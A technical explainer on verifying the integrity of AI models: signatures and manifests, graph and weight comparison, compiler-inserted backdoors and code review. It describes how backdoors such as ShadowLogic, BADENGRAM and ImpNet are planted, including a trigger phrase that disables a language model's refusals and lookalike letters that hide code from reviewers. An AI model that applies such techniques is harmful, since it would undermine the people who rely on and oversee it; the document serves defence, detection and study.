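RSA, one of the older signature schemes, is easy to follow with small numbers. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. If the manifest's hash is 4, the signer calculates 4⁷ = 16,384 and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. To check it, anyone can calculate 16³ = 4,096 and divide by 33, which leaves 4, the manifest's hash. If the intruder's edit changes the hash to 5, the old signature still gives 4, so the check fails. To forge a new signature, the intruder needs a number whose cube leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. Finding one takes a few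 minutes on paper, but real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, and nobody has published a practical method of forging signatures for them.

The signer signs only a short hash, so the size of the model hardly affects how long signing takes. Gan and Ghodsi used a newer scheme based on elliptic curves and measured a signing time of about 9 milliseconds on a GPU.

The private key must not be on the server that holds the model, or an intruder there could sign a new manifest. The signing library *model-signing 1.1.1* supports separate hardware devices that hold the key. The verifier also needs trustworthy copies of the public key and its own program, because an intruder who can replace either can make any model pass.

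An intruder could also replace the model with an older approved version and that version's genuine manifest. Every hash and the signature would be valid, although the organisation might have withdrawn the older model for a good reason. The verifier must therefore check the manifest's version against a separate record of which version is current.

Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, links each signature to an identity, such as a developer's email account or an automated build job. According to Google (2025), this means developers do not have to manage long-lived keys, and a public log records the signatures so that anyone can audit them. A company that watches the log can notice a signature that somebody else made in its name. Users still have to specify whose signature they expect, because otherwise a stranger's model with the stranger's own valid signature would pass.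 IBM's instructions, for example, name one IBM address.

### Standards and current practice

The main standard for signing models is the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) specification, from the Open Source Security Foundation. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that lists every file in the model bundle with its hash. The bundle can include weights, configuration files, tokenisers and datasets, and one signature covers the whole list. Because the signature file is separate, a publisher can sign an existing model without repackaging it. Organisations can sign with Sigstore identities, their own certificates or plain key pairs.

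The signature file has three layers, which Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes from the inside out.

| Layer | What it holds |
|---|---|
| in-toto statement | The name and hash of each file, and the type of claim |
| Signing envelope | The statement and the signature over it |
| Sigstore bundle | The envelope and the certificate or public key for checking the signature |

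The innermost layer uses a general format, which in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines as a list of files with their hashes, a label for the kind of claim, and the claim itself, so publishers can attach other information to the same hashes. ralphbean distinguishes three uses. A model signature helps a user check whether the files are intact and who signed them. A *provenance attestation* is a signed account of how the model was built. A *bill of materials* lists what went into it, including training datasets, the base model and software dependencies.

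Provenance is useful because a manifest does not record what happened before signing. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of industry guidelines for grading how well a producer protects its build process. At the first build level, the producer supplies an account of the build. At the second, a hosted build service generates and signs the account, and at the third, that service is also hardened against tampering. SLSA rates protection against tampering as weak at the second level and strong at the third.

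A bill of materials helps more with tracing than with detection. If a publisher discovers that a base model was bad, an organisation can look up which of its own models depend on it. Two common formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. According to Sigstore's documentation, Cosign, its tool for signing software packages, supports both. Maruseac and colleagues plan to add details such as training data, model version and hardware to the OMS format itself.

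Tools for this are available. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of the model-signing library in 2025, which signs a model with one command and verifies it with another. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduced a component for validating models in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many servers.

It is much harder to tell how many people use them. HiddenLayer, which helped write the OMS specification, named NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle as hubs that were adopting it. IBM's Granite models are another example of adoption. There doesn't appear to be a published 2026 figure for the share of public models that are signed, or for the share of users who check the signatures. The second figure would be more informative, because a signature only helps detect changes if someone verifies it.

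### Why the record must cover more than the weights

In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) added operations to the exported graphs of two language models so that a chosen phrase disabled their refusals of harmful requests. They argue that "traditional model checksums" are ineffective against such a change because it affects the graph and not the learned weights.

A checksum that covers only the weights misses an architectural change that leaves them untouched, such as the path added to the toy spam filter, but a hash over the whole artefact detects it because the new operations have to be stored in the artefact. In an ONNX model they are in the graph file, so that file's hash changes. Large ONNX models often keep the graph in a small file and the weights in separate data files, so a team that hashes only the large files would miss the edit.

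Schulz and colleagues recommend that organisations hash or sign the full graph, so that any change in the operations or their order invalidates the signature. They also propose a public registry of graph hashes for trusted models, and automatic comparison of graphs each time a company redeploys a model. The registry would help people who download from a third party and have no record from the original publisher, but it would need an entry for every legitimate conversion, or it would reject many harmless copies. HiddenLayer, where Schulz works, helped write the OMS standard, which already covers every file in the bundle, so a correctly used OMS signature would detect a ShadowLogic edit made after signing.

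A graph hash alone isn't enough either, because an attacker can add a backdoor without changing the graph. In *BADENGRAM*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) did this to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion weights. About 51 billion of these weights form a memory table, in which the model looks up learned values for short sequences of words. Six other tensors control how the model blends those values into its calculation. The backdoor changes only these six tensors, which make up 0.019% of the model's weights.

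| What the hash covers | ShadowLogic edit | BADENGRAM edit | Changed template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights only | Missed | Detected | Missed |
| Graph only | Detected | Missed | Missed |
| Memory table only | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Every file in the artefact | Detected | Detected | Detected |

Fogel and colleagues also wrote a verifier for such models. The publisher signs a manifest that ties the approved version to the hashes of every weights file and any separately distributed memory file. Before loading the model, the verifier checks the signature, recalculates the hashes and rejects the model if any file is missing, added or modified. In a test on the full Qwen model, it accepted the original and rejected the backdoored version, identifying exactly the six altered tensors. A separate comparison of every tensor in the two versions found the same six differences and no change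 in the metadata.

This is good evidence that the method works on a production-size model, but the result is unsurprising because any changed byte changes a hash. The test involved one model and one kind of edit, and Fogel and colleagues have released the code only to reviewers, so outsiders can't yet repeat it. The more useful lesson is that when the memory is a separate file, the manifest has to tie it to the specific model it belongs with. Otherwise an intruder could combine two genuine files that nobody approved together. Fogel and colleagues add that operators often update memory files routinely and protect them less strictly than the main weights. Each update would need a new signature.

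Their verifier detects changes made after distribution, provided that the signer is trustworthy. They state that it doesn't detect a model that was already malicious when the publisher signed it, a compromised build or signing system, or a change to the model in memory after the check.

### The cost of hashing large models

Hashing reads every byte of the model, so the time it takes grows in proportion to the model's size. Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion weights and takes up 8.6 gigabytes in their tests, takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, depending on the hash function. At that speed, hashing 100 gigabytes would take about five minutes, and hashing a model with 176 billion weights at two bytes each would take about 18 minutes.

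Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, give similar estimates of several minutes for 100 gigabytes and tens of minutes for models near a terabyte. They also estimate 50 to 100 hours to check 10,000 model variants of 50 gigabytes each. This implies 36 to 72 seconds per 100 gigabytes rather than several minutes, so their figures are rough guides at best.

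A delay of several minutes is tolerable for a server that loads a model once a month, but the operators of a service that starts new servers whenever demand rises may be tempted to skip the check. Gan and Ghodsi want a check before every use because insiders can alter a model long after it arrives. They cite an intern who sabotaged AI models at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

Gan and Ghodsi calculate the hashes on the GPU that will run the model. A GPU can work on thousands of blocks at once, which suits a Merkle tree but not ordinary SHA-256 hashing, where each step has to wait for the one before. They compared three designs with standard hashing on a CPU. The fastest design, which hashes the weights where they already are in GPU memory, was between 11 and 269 times as fast as the CPU and needed 54 megabytes of extra memory for GPT2-XL. A design that first copies all the weights into one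 continuous block needed an extra 8.6 gigabytes, as much as the model itself.

The figure of 269 is for SHA-3, a newer hash function that is slow on ordinary processors. Processors have built-in instructions for SHA-256, and the gain for that function was between 1.1 and 30 times across the three designs on the main test machine. On an A100, a data-centre GPU, it reached 52 times for GPT2-XL. A team that already uses SHA-256 should expect gains closer to these. Even these figures probably overstate the GPU's advantage, because the processor hashed the data in a single sequence, whereas a team can hash several weights files at once on different cores if its storage can supply the data quickly enough.

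GPT2-XL was also the largest model in the experiments, and it is about a hundredth the size of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Spoczynski and Melara claim that GPUs can cut the time needed to check a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds. Gan and Ghodsi's results make this plausible, but they don't cover models that must be split across several GPUs. Switching methods also takes some coordination, because the root of a Merkle tree differs from the ordinary SHA-256 hash of the same file. The publisher therefore has to sign the kind of hash that the user will calculate.

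### What a valid signature does not show

A valid signature shows that someone with the signing key, or control of the signing identity, signed a particular list of hashes. Any assurance that the model is safe depends on the signer's honesty and knowledge. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) therefore advises users to decide whether they trust the signer before they check the signature. If the signer is found to have made a false claim, users can trust that signer less in future. This is sensible for a long relationship with a supplier, but it doesn't protect the first user the supplier deceives.

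An honest signer can also sign a bad model, for example if a tampered export tool has already altered its graph. Google's guarantee holds only "assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised". A provenance attestation narrows the problem by identifying the build service and its inputs, but a compromised service can produce a valid attestation for a bad model. An independent team that repeats the export from the approved weights and compares the result with the signed model is more likely to find the change.

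Attackers can also gain control of signing keys and identities. Spoczynski and Melara list stolen signing keys, fraudulent certificates and false timestamps among the attacks on a signing system. Any of these can let an attacker produce a signature that passes every cryptographic check. Sigstore's public log may expose the misuse, but only if the real owner of the key or identity looks at it, and perhaps only after users have loaded the model.

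A signature also applies only to the bytes that the verifier read. If a processor checks a file and then copies it to a GPU, someone who controls the machine can alter the weights between the check and the copy. Slow checks widen this gap because operators reuse an earlier "passed" result instead of hashing the files again. Hashing the weights in GPU memory before the model starts, as Gan and Ghodsi do, closes the gap but doesn't detect later changes.

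## Comparing models after an authorised conversion or update

Converting, quantising or fine-tuning a model changes its hashes, whether or not someone has also added a backdoor. The inspector therefore has to check whether the authorised step explains the whole difference between the old version and the new one. This requires a copy of the approved model from before the step and a record of the tool that made the change, its version and the settings used.

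### Comparing the graphs

A plain text comparison of two graph files is little use after most conversions, because converters rename operations, reorder them and merge neighbouring ones. It is better to compare the calculations:

1. Put both graphs in a standard form. Ignore names, remove operations that do nothing and split merged operations into their parts.
2. Match the inputs and weights by value, allowing for changes of layout such as swapped rows and columns.
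3. Match operations that do the same thing to inputs that already match. The matching spreads from the inputs towards the output.
4. Where the graphs still differ, apply known rewrites, which are pairs of different operations that always give the same result.
5. List what is left over: operations, constants, *buffers* (stored numbers that training does not adjust, such as a table of positions) and paths from input to output.

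*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and Hu, 2026) describes a tool, EMERGE, that works similarly. In the paper's example, two programs run GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. One uses an operation named "addmm" where the other uses "linear", which takes the weights with rows and columns swapped. Once EMERGE has matched the swapped weights, a single rewrite accounts for the difference, and the tool can reuse it in every later layer.

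The toy spam filter has five operations when written as a graph. Suppose an approved converter merges two of them, and an intruder adds the gated branch described earlier, which subtracts 100 from the score if an email has exactly 13 links and 4 earlier messages.

| Approved graph | Converted graph | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the two counts into decimals | Same | Direct match |
| Multiply by the first four weights | Merged with the next operation | Known rewrite |
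| Replace negative sums with zero | Merged with the previous operation | Known rewrite |
| Multiply by the last two weights | Same | Direct match |
| – | Compare the counts with 13 and 4 | None |
| – | Output 1 if both are equal, otherwise 0 | None |
| – | Multiply by −100 | None |
| – | Add the result to the score | None |
| Check whether the score is above zero | Same operation, different input | None until the addition has one |

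The comparison leaves four operations and the constants 13, 4 and −100. Each operation is ordinary, since models contain many multiplications and additions, but the path they form is much more suspicious. In the approved graph, every path from the email to the score passes through the step that replaces negative sums with zero. The new path bypasses that step and all six weights.

Software can check for this by finding each operation's *dominators*, the earlier operations that every path to it must pass through. *Magneton* (2025), which describes a tool for finding wasted energy in AI systems, uses dominators to narrow the search for matching parts of two graphs. Comparing every possible group of operations would take about 2^(n+m) comparisons for graphs of n and m operations. That is about 8,000 for the five and eight operations here, and too many to run for graphs with thousands of operations.

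Leftover items are not proof of tampering. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small model that calculates ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1)/√1.0, which a compiler shortens to 0.1x + 0.2. The original does not contain the constant 0.2, but the inspector can recalculate it as 0.3 − 0.1, whereas no such calculation produces the 13 in the spam filter.

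The rewrites need checking, because a careless one can make the comparison accept a backdoor. Converters often add a fixed number, called a bias, after a multiplication. A rewrite that permits this should require the added number to be constant. Otherwise, it will also permit the intruder's addition, which depends on the email.

### How well the graph tools work

EMERGE found 10 of 13 known bugs in two widely used programs for running language models, and traced 6 of them to the exact operation. It also found 8 bugs that nobody had reported. Confirming that two correct versions matched took between 11 seconds and 6 minutes for models with up to 12 billion weights.

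These results are good for honest mistakes, but an attacker's changes could be harder to detect. EMERGE proposes its own rewrites by looking for operations that produce similar values on test inputs. On a clean email, the added branch doesn't change the spam filter's score, so the tool might propose a rewrite that removes the branch. It then tries to prove each rewrite correct, or tests it on random inputs if the operations are too complicated. Random inputs would hardly ever contain the trigger. Of the 86 rewrites in the main experiment, 22 had passed only random tests. Zhan and colleagues saw no false matches but acknowledge that such rewrites could cause them. An inspector looking for tampering should review by hand any rewrites that passed only random tests.

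*Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes Scalify, which uses rewrite rules rather than test inputs to compare a simple version of a model with one that engineers have split across many processors. Large models repeat the same layer many times, so Scalify checks each distinct layer once and reuses the result. It can therefore check Llama-3.1-405B, which has 405 billion weights, within minutes on an ordinary machine. If its rules are correct, Scalify should never declare two different calculations equal, although it may fail to match two equal ones. A false alarm is the better error when checking for tampering, because it takes up an engineer's time, whereas a false match leaves a backdoor undetected.

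### Checking converted weights

The weights may differ even when the graphs match. The BADENGRAM backdoor, for example, changed six tensors but no operations. The weight differences an inspector should expect depend on which conversion or update was authorised.

| Authorised step | Difference to expect in the weights |
|---|---|
| Change of file format | None, apart from layout |
| Rounding to the nearest step s | At most s/2 per weight, within the format's range |
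| Quantisation that compensates for errors | Sometimes more than s/2 |
| Merging an adapter of rank r | A matrix of rank at most r, plus rounding |
| Full fine-tuning | No fixed limit |

After a change of format, the inspector should require the values to match exactly. By default, EMERGE treats values as matching if they are within about 0.01 of each other. That is reasonable for finding bugs, but it would let someone change a weight from 0.004 to 0.009 undetected.

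The simplest kind of quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a step s, so no weight moves by more than s/2. With a step of 0.01, a weight of 0.1234 becomes 0.12, a move of 0.0034, which is within the limit of 0.005. A weight that went from 0.12 to 0.15 moved by 0.03, six times the limit, so rounding can't have caused the change. Checking each weight against this limit leaves an intruder almost no freedom, because only one multiple of s lies within s/2 of the original weight, unless that weight is exactly halfway between two.

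The inspector must take the step size s from the authorised settings or recalculate it from the approved weights. If the inspector takes it from the new file, an intruder can record a larger step and get a larger allowance. Weights outside the format's range can legitimately change by more than the allowance. For example, eight bits with a step of 0.01 can cover −1.28 to 1.27, so a weight of 1.40 becomes 1.27, a change of 0.13.

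Other methods move some weights further to keep the model's outputs accurate. One is GPTQ, which rounds some weights and then adjusts the remaining ones to make up for the error. Suppose two weights, 0.124 and 0.234, always multiply the same input, so only their sum of 0.358 matters. Ordinary rounding gives 0.12 and 0.23, and the sum is 0.008 too low. Compensation also rounds the first weight to 0.12, but adds the lost 0.004 to the second before rounding it, so 0.234 becomes 0.238 and then 0.24. The sum is now only 0.002 too high, but the second weight has moved by 0.006, which is more than half the rounding step of 0.01.

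*Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) analyses a simplified GPTQ that adjusts weights and then rounds them, with rounding adding up to half a step to the earlier adjustment. *The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (2025) proves a limit on the error GPTQ causes in a layer's output, assuming that no weight falls outside the quantisation range. Many different sets of weights could meet that limit, including some that an intruder chose. The better check is to run GPTQ again on the approved weights with the same settings and sample data, and compare the results.

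### Checking a merged adapter

The common LoRA type of adapter changes a weight matrix W by adding the product of two much thinner matrices. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2025), which uses LoRA to adapt image models to recognise dividing cells, gives the standard form. If W has m rows and n columns, the merged matrix is

W' = W + γBA

where B has m rows and r columns, A has r rows and n columns, and γ is a scaling factor. The *rank* of a matrix is the number of its rows that are independent, meaning that no combination of the others produces them. The product BA can't have a rank above r.

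For example, if r is 1, B is the column 1, 2, 3 and A is the row 0.1, 0, 0.2, their product is

0.1  0  0.2
0.2  0  0.4
0.3  0  0.6

Each row is a multiple of the first, so the rank is 1. If an intruder also adds 0.5 to the middle number, the second row becomes 0.2, 0.5, 0.4, which is no longer a multiple of the first, so the rank rises to 2.

Rounding slightly changes every number in W', so the exact rank of W' − W is usually higher than r. The inspector therefore calculates the *singular values* of W' − W, which measure how much of the difference lies in each independent direction. After a rank-16 merge, there should be at most 16 large values, followed by a sharp drop. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (2024) used this kind of drop to estimate the ranks of adapters and got every rank right in its tests. It also shows how to compare two fine-tuned models without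 their shared original. If their adapters have ranks 8 and 16, the difference between the models can't have a rank above 24.

A seventeenth large singular value would need an explanation, but finding sixteen or fewer doesn't show that the adapter was the approved one, because a malicious adapter can also have rank 16. If the organisation kept the approved adapter file, the inspector can do a much stronger check by merging it again and comparing every weight. In either case, tensors that the adapter doesn't cover should be identical to the originals.

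### Repeating a fine-tuning run

Although full fine-tuning can change any weight by any amount, comparing weights can still help test a claim about where a model came from. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) uses differences between models to work out which was fine-tuned from which, with high accuracy on a collection of more than 500 models. But a model descended from the approved one can still contain a backdoor that someone added later.

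Checking the whole difference requires repeating the training. Even with the same data, code, settings and random choices, this may not produce the same weights. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. In common 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different GPUs add long lists of numbers in different orders, and the small differences that result compound with each training step.

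*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that careful settings can make training repeatable on one platform and software release, but generally not across GPU types or software versions. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) found experimentally that runs on one type of GPU matched exactly, while runs on different types produced different models. Controlling the rounding removed the differences between three NVIDIA GPUs, both when training an image classifier and when fine-tuning GPT-2.

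*OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a language model whose entire training run can be repeated bit for bit, even on ordinary processors and consumer GPUs. The developers released the data and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, so an auditor can start at one checkpoint, repeat 100 steps and check whether the result matches the next checkpoint. The main calculations ran several times slower than with standard software, which is a serious drawback for a large model but may be acceptable for a short fine-tuning run.

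Spot-checking a training run saves work but can easily miss tampering. If someone tampered with one of 1,000 training segments, an auditor who repeats 50 at random has a 5% chance of choosing it. Edits made after training are easier to detect. If the last checkpoint before the end is sound, the auditor only has to repeat the final segment and compare the result with the delivered weights.

The alternative is a provenance attestation for the training run that lists the hashes of the starting model, data, code and final weights. It is much cheaper, but only as trustworthy as the service that signed it. Childress and colleagues describe a compromise in which several cloud providers run the same training job and the customer compares their intermediate checkpoints. This multiplies the cost and works only if the providers don't collude.

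### A backdoor added by the compiler

In *ImpNet* (2022, later published at the 2024 SaTML security conference), Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues tested what happens when the compiler itself is malicious. They modified TVM, a widely used compiler, so that it added a detector and a gate to the model's graph as a backdoor. The backdoor worked on every triggered input. An inspector would see very different things depending on where they looked.

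| What the inspector examines | What ImpNet leaves there |
|---|---|
| Training data, model code and trained weights | Nothing |
| The compiler's source code | The lines that insert the backdoor |
| The graph before the insertion | Nothing |
| The graph after the insertion | A detector and a new path to the output |
| The compiled program | Three extra functions and about 600 extra lines |
| Outputs on clean inputs | Nothing |

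Reviewing the compiler's source works only if the reviewer has the source of the compiler that ran and reads it line by line. Automatic scanners miss the inserted code because they look for programming errors such as memory overflows, and it contains none.

Comparing graphs would reveal the extra path, as in the spam filter, but the inspector would need the graph that comes out of the insertion step, because the one that goes into the compiler is clean. The altered graph exists only inside the compiler, and a malicious compiler could save a clean copy for inspectors instead. An attacker could also make the change later, after the compiler has broken the graph into smaller instructions, and then no graph would contain it.

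Clifford and colleagues examined the compiled program with Ghidra, a tool that turns machine code back into code people can read. In a compiled version of the language model BERT, the top-level structure was unchanged. The 600 lines were added to a function of about 12,000 lines, in a program of several tens of thousands. The names of the three extra functions gave clues to their purpose, but an attacker who distributes a ready-compiled model can remove such names, and 114 functions in the test program already had none.

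Clifford and colleagues consider it generally intractable to find the backdoor in the compiled program without knowing the attack in advance. That is convincing for someone who has only that program. But the 600 extra lines would be conspicuous in a comparison with a clean build from the same compiler version.

### Building the model twice

A second build is useful only if it doesn't share the compromised part. Suppose one team compiles the approved model with the supplier's ready-made compiler, and another uses the same version of the compiler but builds it from source code it has reviewed. If the process is repeatable, both teams should produce identical files, and an ImpNet backdoor inserted by the ready-made compiler would make the files differ. If both teams download the ready-made compiler, their files will contain the same backdoor and match.

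Compiling the compiler requires another compiler, which raises the same problem. Ken Thompson showed in 1984 that a compromised compiler can insert its backdoor into new compilers even when their source code is clean. The two teams should therefore start with tools from different suppliers.

Even untampered builds of the same model often differ. Compilers may write the date or a folder name into the file, and some test the speed of several versions of an operation on the machine and keep the fastest, which can vary between builds. Engineers can set the date to a constant value and record the compiler's choices for reuse. Closed-source compilers are a harder problem because only the supplier can build them. Clifford and colleagues urge users of safety-critical models to reject both these compilers and models that come already compiled. They acknowledge that this may make models slower.

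If the second team uses a different compiler, the two programs won't match byte for byte, so the inspector can only compare their outputs. Chen and colleagues did this for three ordinary compilers and three image classifiers. The largest differences ranged from about 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶, and the predicted labels were the same for all 100 test images. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) shows that fixing the order of additions can remove such differences for one important kind of layer, whose outputs were identical on three generations of NVIDIA GPU. But even exact agreement on clean inputs doesn't rule out an ImpNet.

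Childress and colleagues point out that repeatable builds also let inspectors compare the intermediate graphs. Inspectors can then find the first stage of compilation where the builds differ and look for the cause there.

### Where comparison fails

Like a hash check, a comparison misses a backdoor that was already in the approved model, and the authorised conversion or update may activate it. Clifford and colleagues cite earlier work on backdoors that do nothing at full precision and start working after quantisation. The inspector would find that every weight had moved by less than half a quantisation step, as expected from rounding.

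Chen and colleagues achieved something similar with unmodified compilers, which made only legitimate changes to the graph. They prepared the weights of six image models so that the tiny rounding differences from compilation switched on a hidden behaviour. Before compilation, the trigger did no better than chance and four backdoor detectors detected nothing unusual. Afterwards, the trigger worked in 96.6% to 100% of cases, while at least 99.9% of clean images kept the same label. In one test, they aimed the attack at a single combination of compiler and hardware, and the trigger worked there but not on five others. An approval should therefore specify the compiler and hardware, and the team should examine the compiled model as well as the original.

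Comparison also fails when there are too many differences to review. Childress and colleagues say that backdoors spread over many layers frequently defeat graph comparison because each piece looks harmless. Each piece still appears as a difference, so reviewers can catch it if they must match every difference to an authorised rewrite, instead of flagging only those that look dangerous. A team can keep the list short by comparing after each step instead of once at the end, and by treating the same rewrite in 80 identical layers as one item.

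Some models have no complete graph to compare, because their code chooses the operations while it runs. Tools such as EMERGE record the operations that a test input activates, so they miss any branch that no test input reaches. This explains two of the three bugs that EMERGE missed. A backdoor behind such a branch would be absent from the recorded graph unless the inspector used the trigger, so the inspector also has to compare the model's code. Another option is to deploy the recorded graph itself. This removes the unrecorded branches, including any that the model legitimately needs for unusual inputs.

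## Inspecting a model when there is no approved copy to compare

Someone who downloads a converted model from a stranger may have nothing to compare it with. They can still read its code and graph, searching thousands of legitimate operations for the detector, gate and effect described earlier. They can also run a scanner that searches for suspicious patterns. A scanner match or a reviewer's suspicion is only a starting point for investigation. For a few narrow properties, software can prove that no input, with or without a trigger, will make the model break a rule.

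### What reviewers notice in the code

Childress and colleagues write that only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an injected backdoor in a user study. Their survey misreports the study, which appears in Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*. The participants were 11 people from one university's computer science department, including five undergraduates. They carried out 55 reviews, 30 of them on models with a backdoor, and found the backdoor in 11 of those 30, so the 37% is a share of reviews rather than of people.

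In the first part of the study, the participants didn't know backdoors were involved. They saw the Python code of two image models at a time, had a minute to read each, and chose the one they preferred. In 36 of the comparisons, one model had a backdoor, and participants chose that model 12 times. Their main reasons were simple code, coding style and familiarity. The few who noticed the added code usually dismissed it as something they didn't understand.

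Langford and colleagues then explained what an architectural backdoor does and warned that the next models might contain one. Participants had two minutes per model to point out anything suspicious.

| Model | Reviews | Found the backdoor | Suspected harmless code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GoogLeNet | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| Swin Transformer | 6 | 1 | 3 |
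| MobileNetV2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| AlexNet | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All six | 30 | 11 | 17 |
| Eight clean models | 25 | – | 10 |

These totals are the sums of the rows. The paper prints 10 and 19 instead of 11 and 17, but only 11 out of 30 gives its figure of 37%.

Detection rates varied widely between models. Reviewers found the backdoor in 8 of 11 reviews of ConvNeXt and EfficientNetV2, but in only 3 of 19 reviews of the other four models. GoogLeNet's backdoor was in the last layer and read the model's own outputs, where few people would look for a detector. In the Swin Transformer, some variables that appeared to be named "x" used Cyrillic or Coptic letters that look the same. The code editor highlighted these letters and showed a warning, yet only one reviewer in six identified the backdoor. A text search for non-Latin characters would have found the letters quickly.

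Across both groups of models, 27 of the 38 suspicions were about harmless code. The most common was about a standard piece of code that downloads weights from an outside link. This code was reasonable to question, since whoever controls the link could replace the weights, but it wasn't the backdoor.

Langford and colleagues describe these results as anecdotal because the sample was small. Two minutes is also far less time than a professional audit would take. In 2026, Briglia and colleagues gave reviewers more time to examine vision-language models, and the reviewers did worse. The 14 participants were one master's student, ten PhD students and three people from industry. Each had 15 minutes to compare a clean and an altered version of the code for two models, Qwen3-VL and BLIP. Eight preferred the altered Qwen3-VL, ten preferred the altered BLIP, and none raised a security concern.

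Briglia and colleagues then warned the participants, described the kind of backdoor to look for and gave them five more minutes. One person found the backdoor in Qwen3-VL and nobody found the one in BLIP, or one success in 28 chances.

In some ways this was an easy test. The participants were given only the relevant files, whereas a real reviewer would have to find them among all the other code a model depends on. They also had the clean versions, so a file comparison tool could have narrowed the search to the 1–1.5% of each file that the backdoor changed. The study is good evidence that people miss these backdoors when they simply read the code, but much weaker evidence about what a specialist could find with tools and a few days of work.

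In January 2024, Langford and colleagues also tested Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 as reviewers of the six altered models. When asked simply whether anything looked suspicious, Bard identified half of the backdoors. GPT-3.5 mentioned only the lookalike letters and suggested that they might be a typo. The paper's claim that language models outperform humans is therefore based only on Bard's results. Bard also often pointed at harmless parts, and the test included no clean models, so it couldn't measure a false-alarm rate. Both chatbots are long out of date. Current models may do much better, but a fair test would need to include clean code.

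### Where an inspector should look

Langford and colleagues suggest that inspectors concentrate on the few places where an attacker could put a detector without knowing the weights, which is a better use of time than reading the model's code from top to bottom. These places are the raw input, the final output and the output of any layer whose weights will stay fixed, because elsewhere the meaning of the numbers depends on training. The inspector traces the data from each place and checks that nothing interferes with it on the way to the trainable layers.

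This is good advice for someone who will train the model from scratch, but it isn't enough for a model that comes already trained, because the attacker knows the weights too. For example, Küchler and colleagues placed their detector inside the first attention layer of a language model. The detector adds up some intermediate values and compares the sum with a constant, which they had calculated by running the trigger phrase through the model.

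The inspector should examine the graph after export and optimisation, because other views can leave out the backdoor. PyTorch's printed model summary lists named components and can omit operations that have no learned weights. According to Langford and colleagues, the drawing tool torchviz also omits them. Briglia and colleagues stored the effect of their backdoor in a buffer, which does not appear in the list of trainable weights. The inspector should therefore also list every buffer and constant and find out what each is for.

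The following features deserve a closer look:

- a path that carries the input around the learned layers;
- a long run of operations with no learned weights;
- a comparison with a constant that has no obvious purpose;
- a multiplier that stays at zero throughout ordinary testing.

None of these is proof. For instance, many trained networks contain units that happen to output zero on almost every input. But an inspector with white-box access can test a suspicious branch without knowing the trigger. The inspector can delete the branch and run the ordinary benchmarks again. If no answer changes, the branch does nothing in normal use. The inspector can also force the gate open by setting the detector's output to 1. In the toy spam filter, this would subtract 100 from every score, and nearly all the spam would get through.

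The detector may also reveal the trigger. Briglia and colleagues' detector compares each token's ID with a stored number, so anyone who finds that number can look up the trigger in the tokeniser. The sum that Küchler and colleagues use reveals less, because different phrases can produce similar sums.

### Auditing the model's activations

Because their reviewers had missed the code, Briglia and colleagues also tried to detect the backdoor from its effect on the model's *activations*, the intermediate values it calculates for a given input. Neighbouring layers usually produce similar activations, but a backdoor that adds a large vector at one layer disturbs this pattern.

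The measure they use is *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose one layer produces the values 3 and 1, and the next produces 3 and 2. Their similarity is

(3×3 + 1×2) / (√(3² + 1²) × √(3² + 2²)) = 11 / 11.4 = 0.96

If a backdoor adds −4 and 3 at the second layer, its values become −1 and 5, and the similarity falls to 0.12.

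The audit calculates such similarities for every pair of neighbouring layers. This gives 12 numbers per input for BLIP and 108 for Qwen3-VL, where Briglia and colleagues used three versions of the measure for each of 36 steps between layers. They then trained an isolation forest, a standard method for finding unusual data, on the numbers from clean inputs. It repeatedly splits the examples at random values and treats an example as unusual if only a few splits isolate it. The method needs no approved copy of the model because the suspect model behaves normally on clean inputs, so its own results show what is normal.

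| | BLIP, image search | Qwen3-VL, refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered inputs flagged | 92.4% (1,386 of 1,500) | 100% (500 of 500) |
| Clean inputs flagged | 9.93% | 2.6% |
| Trigger correctly named as the main cause | 94.0% | 99.8% |
| Alert disappears without the trigger | 87.8% | 98.2% |

The last two rows are useful to an investigator. After an alert, the audit identifies the word that contributed most to it, and this word was nearly always the trigger.

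However, the audit flags inputs, not files. If an inspector runs it before deployment and no test input contains the trigger, it has nothing to detect. It is more useful on a live service, where the attacker has to supply the trigger, but false alarms would be a problem. A service with a million clean requests a day would have 26,000 false alerts at the Qwen3-VL rate and about 99,000 at the BLIP rate.

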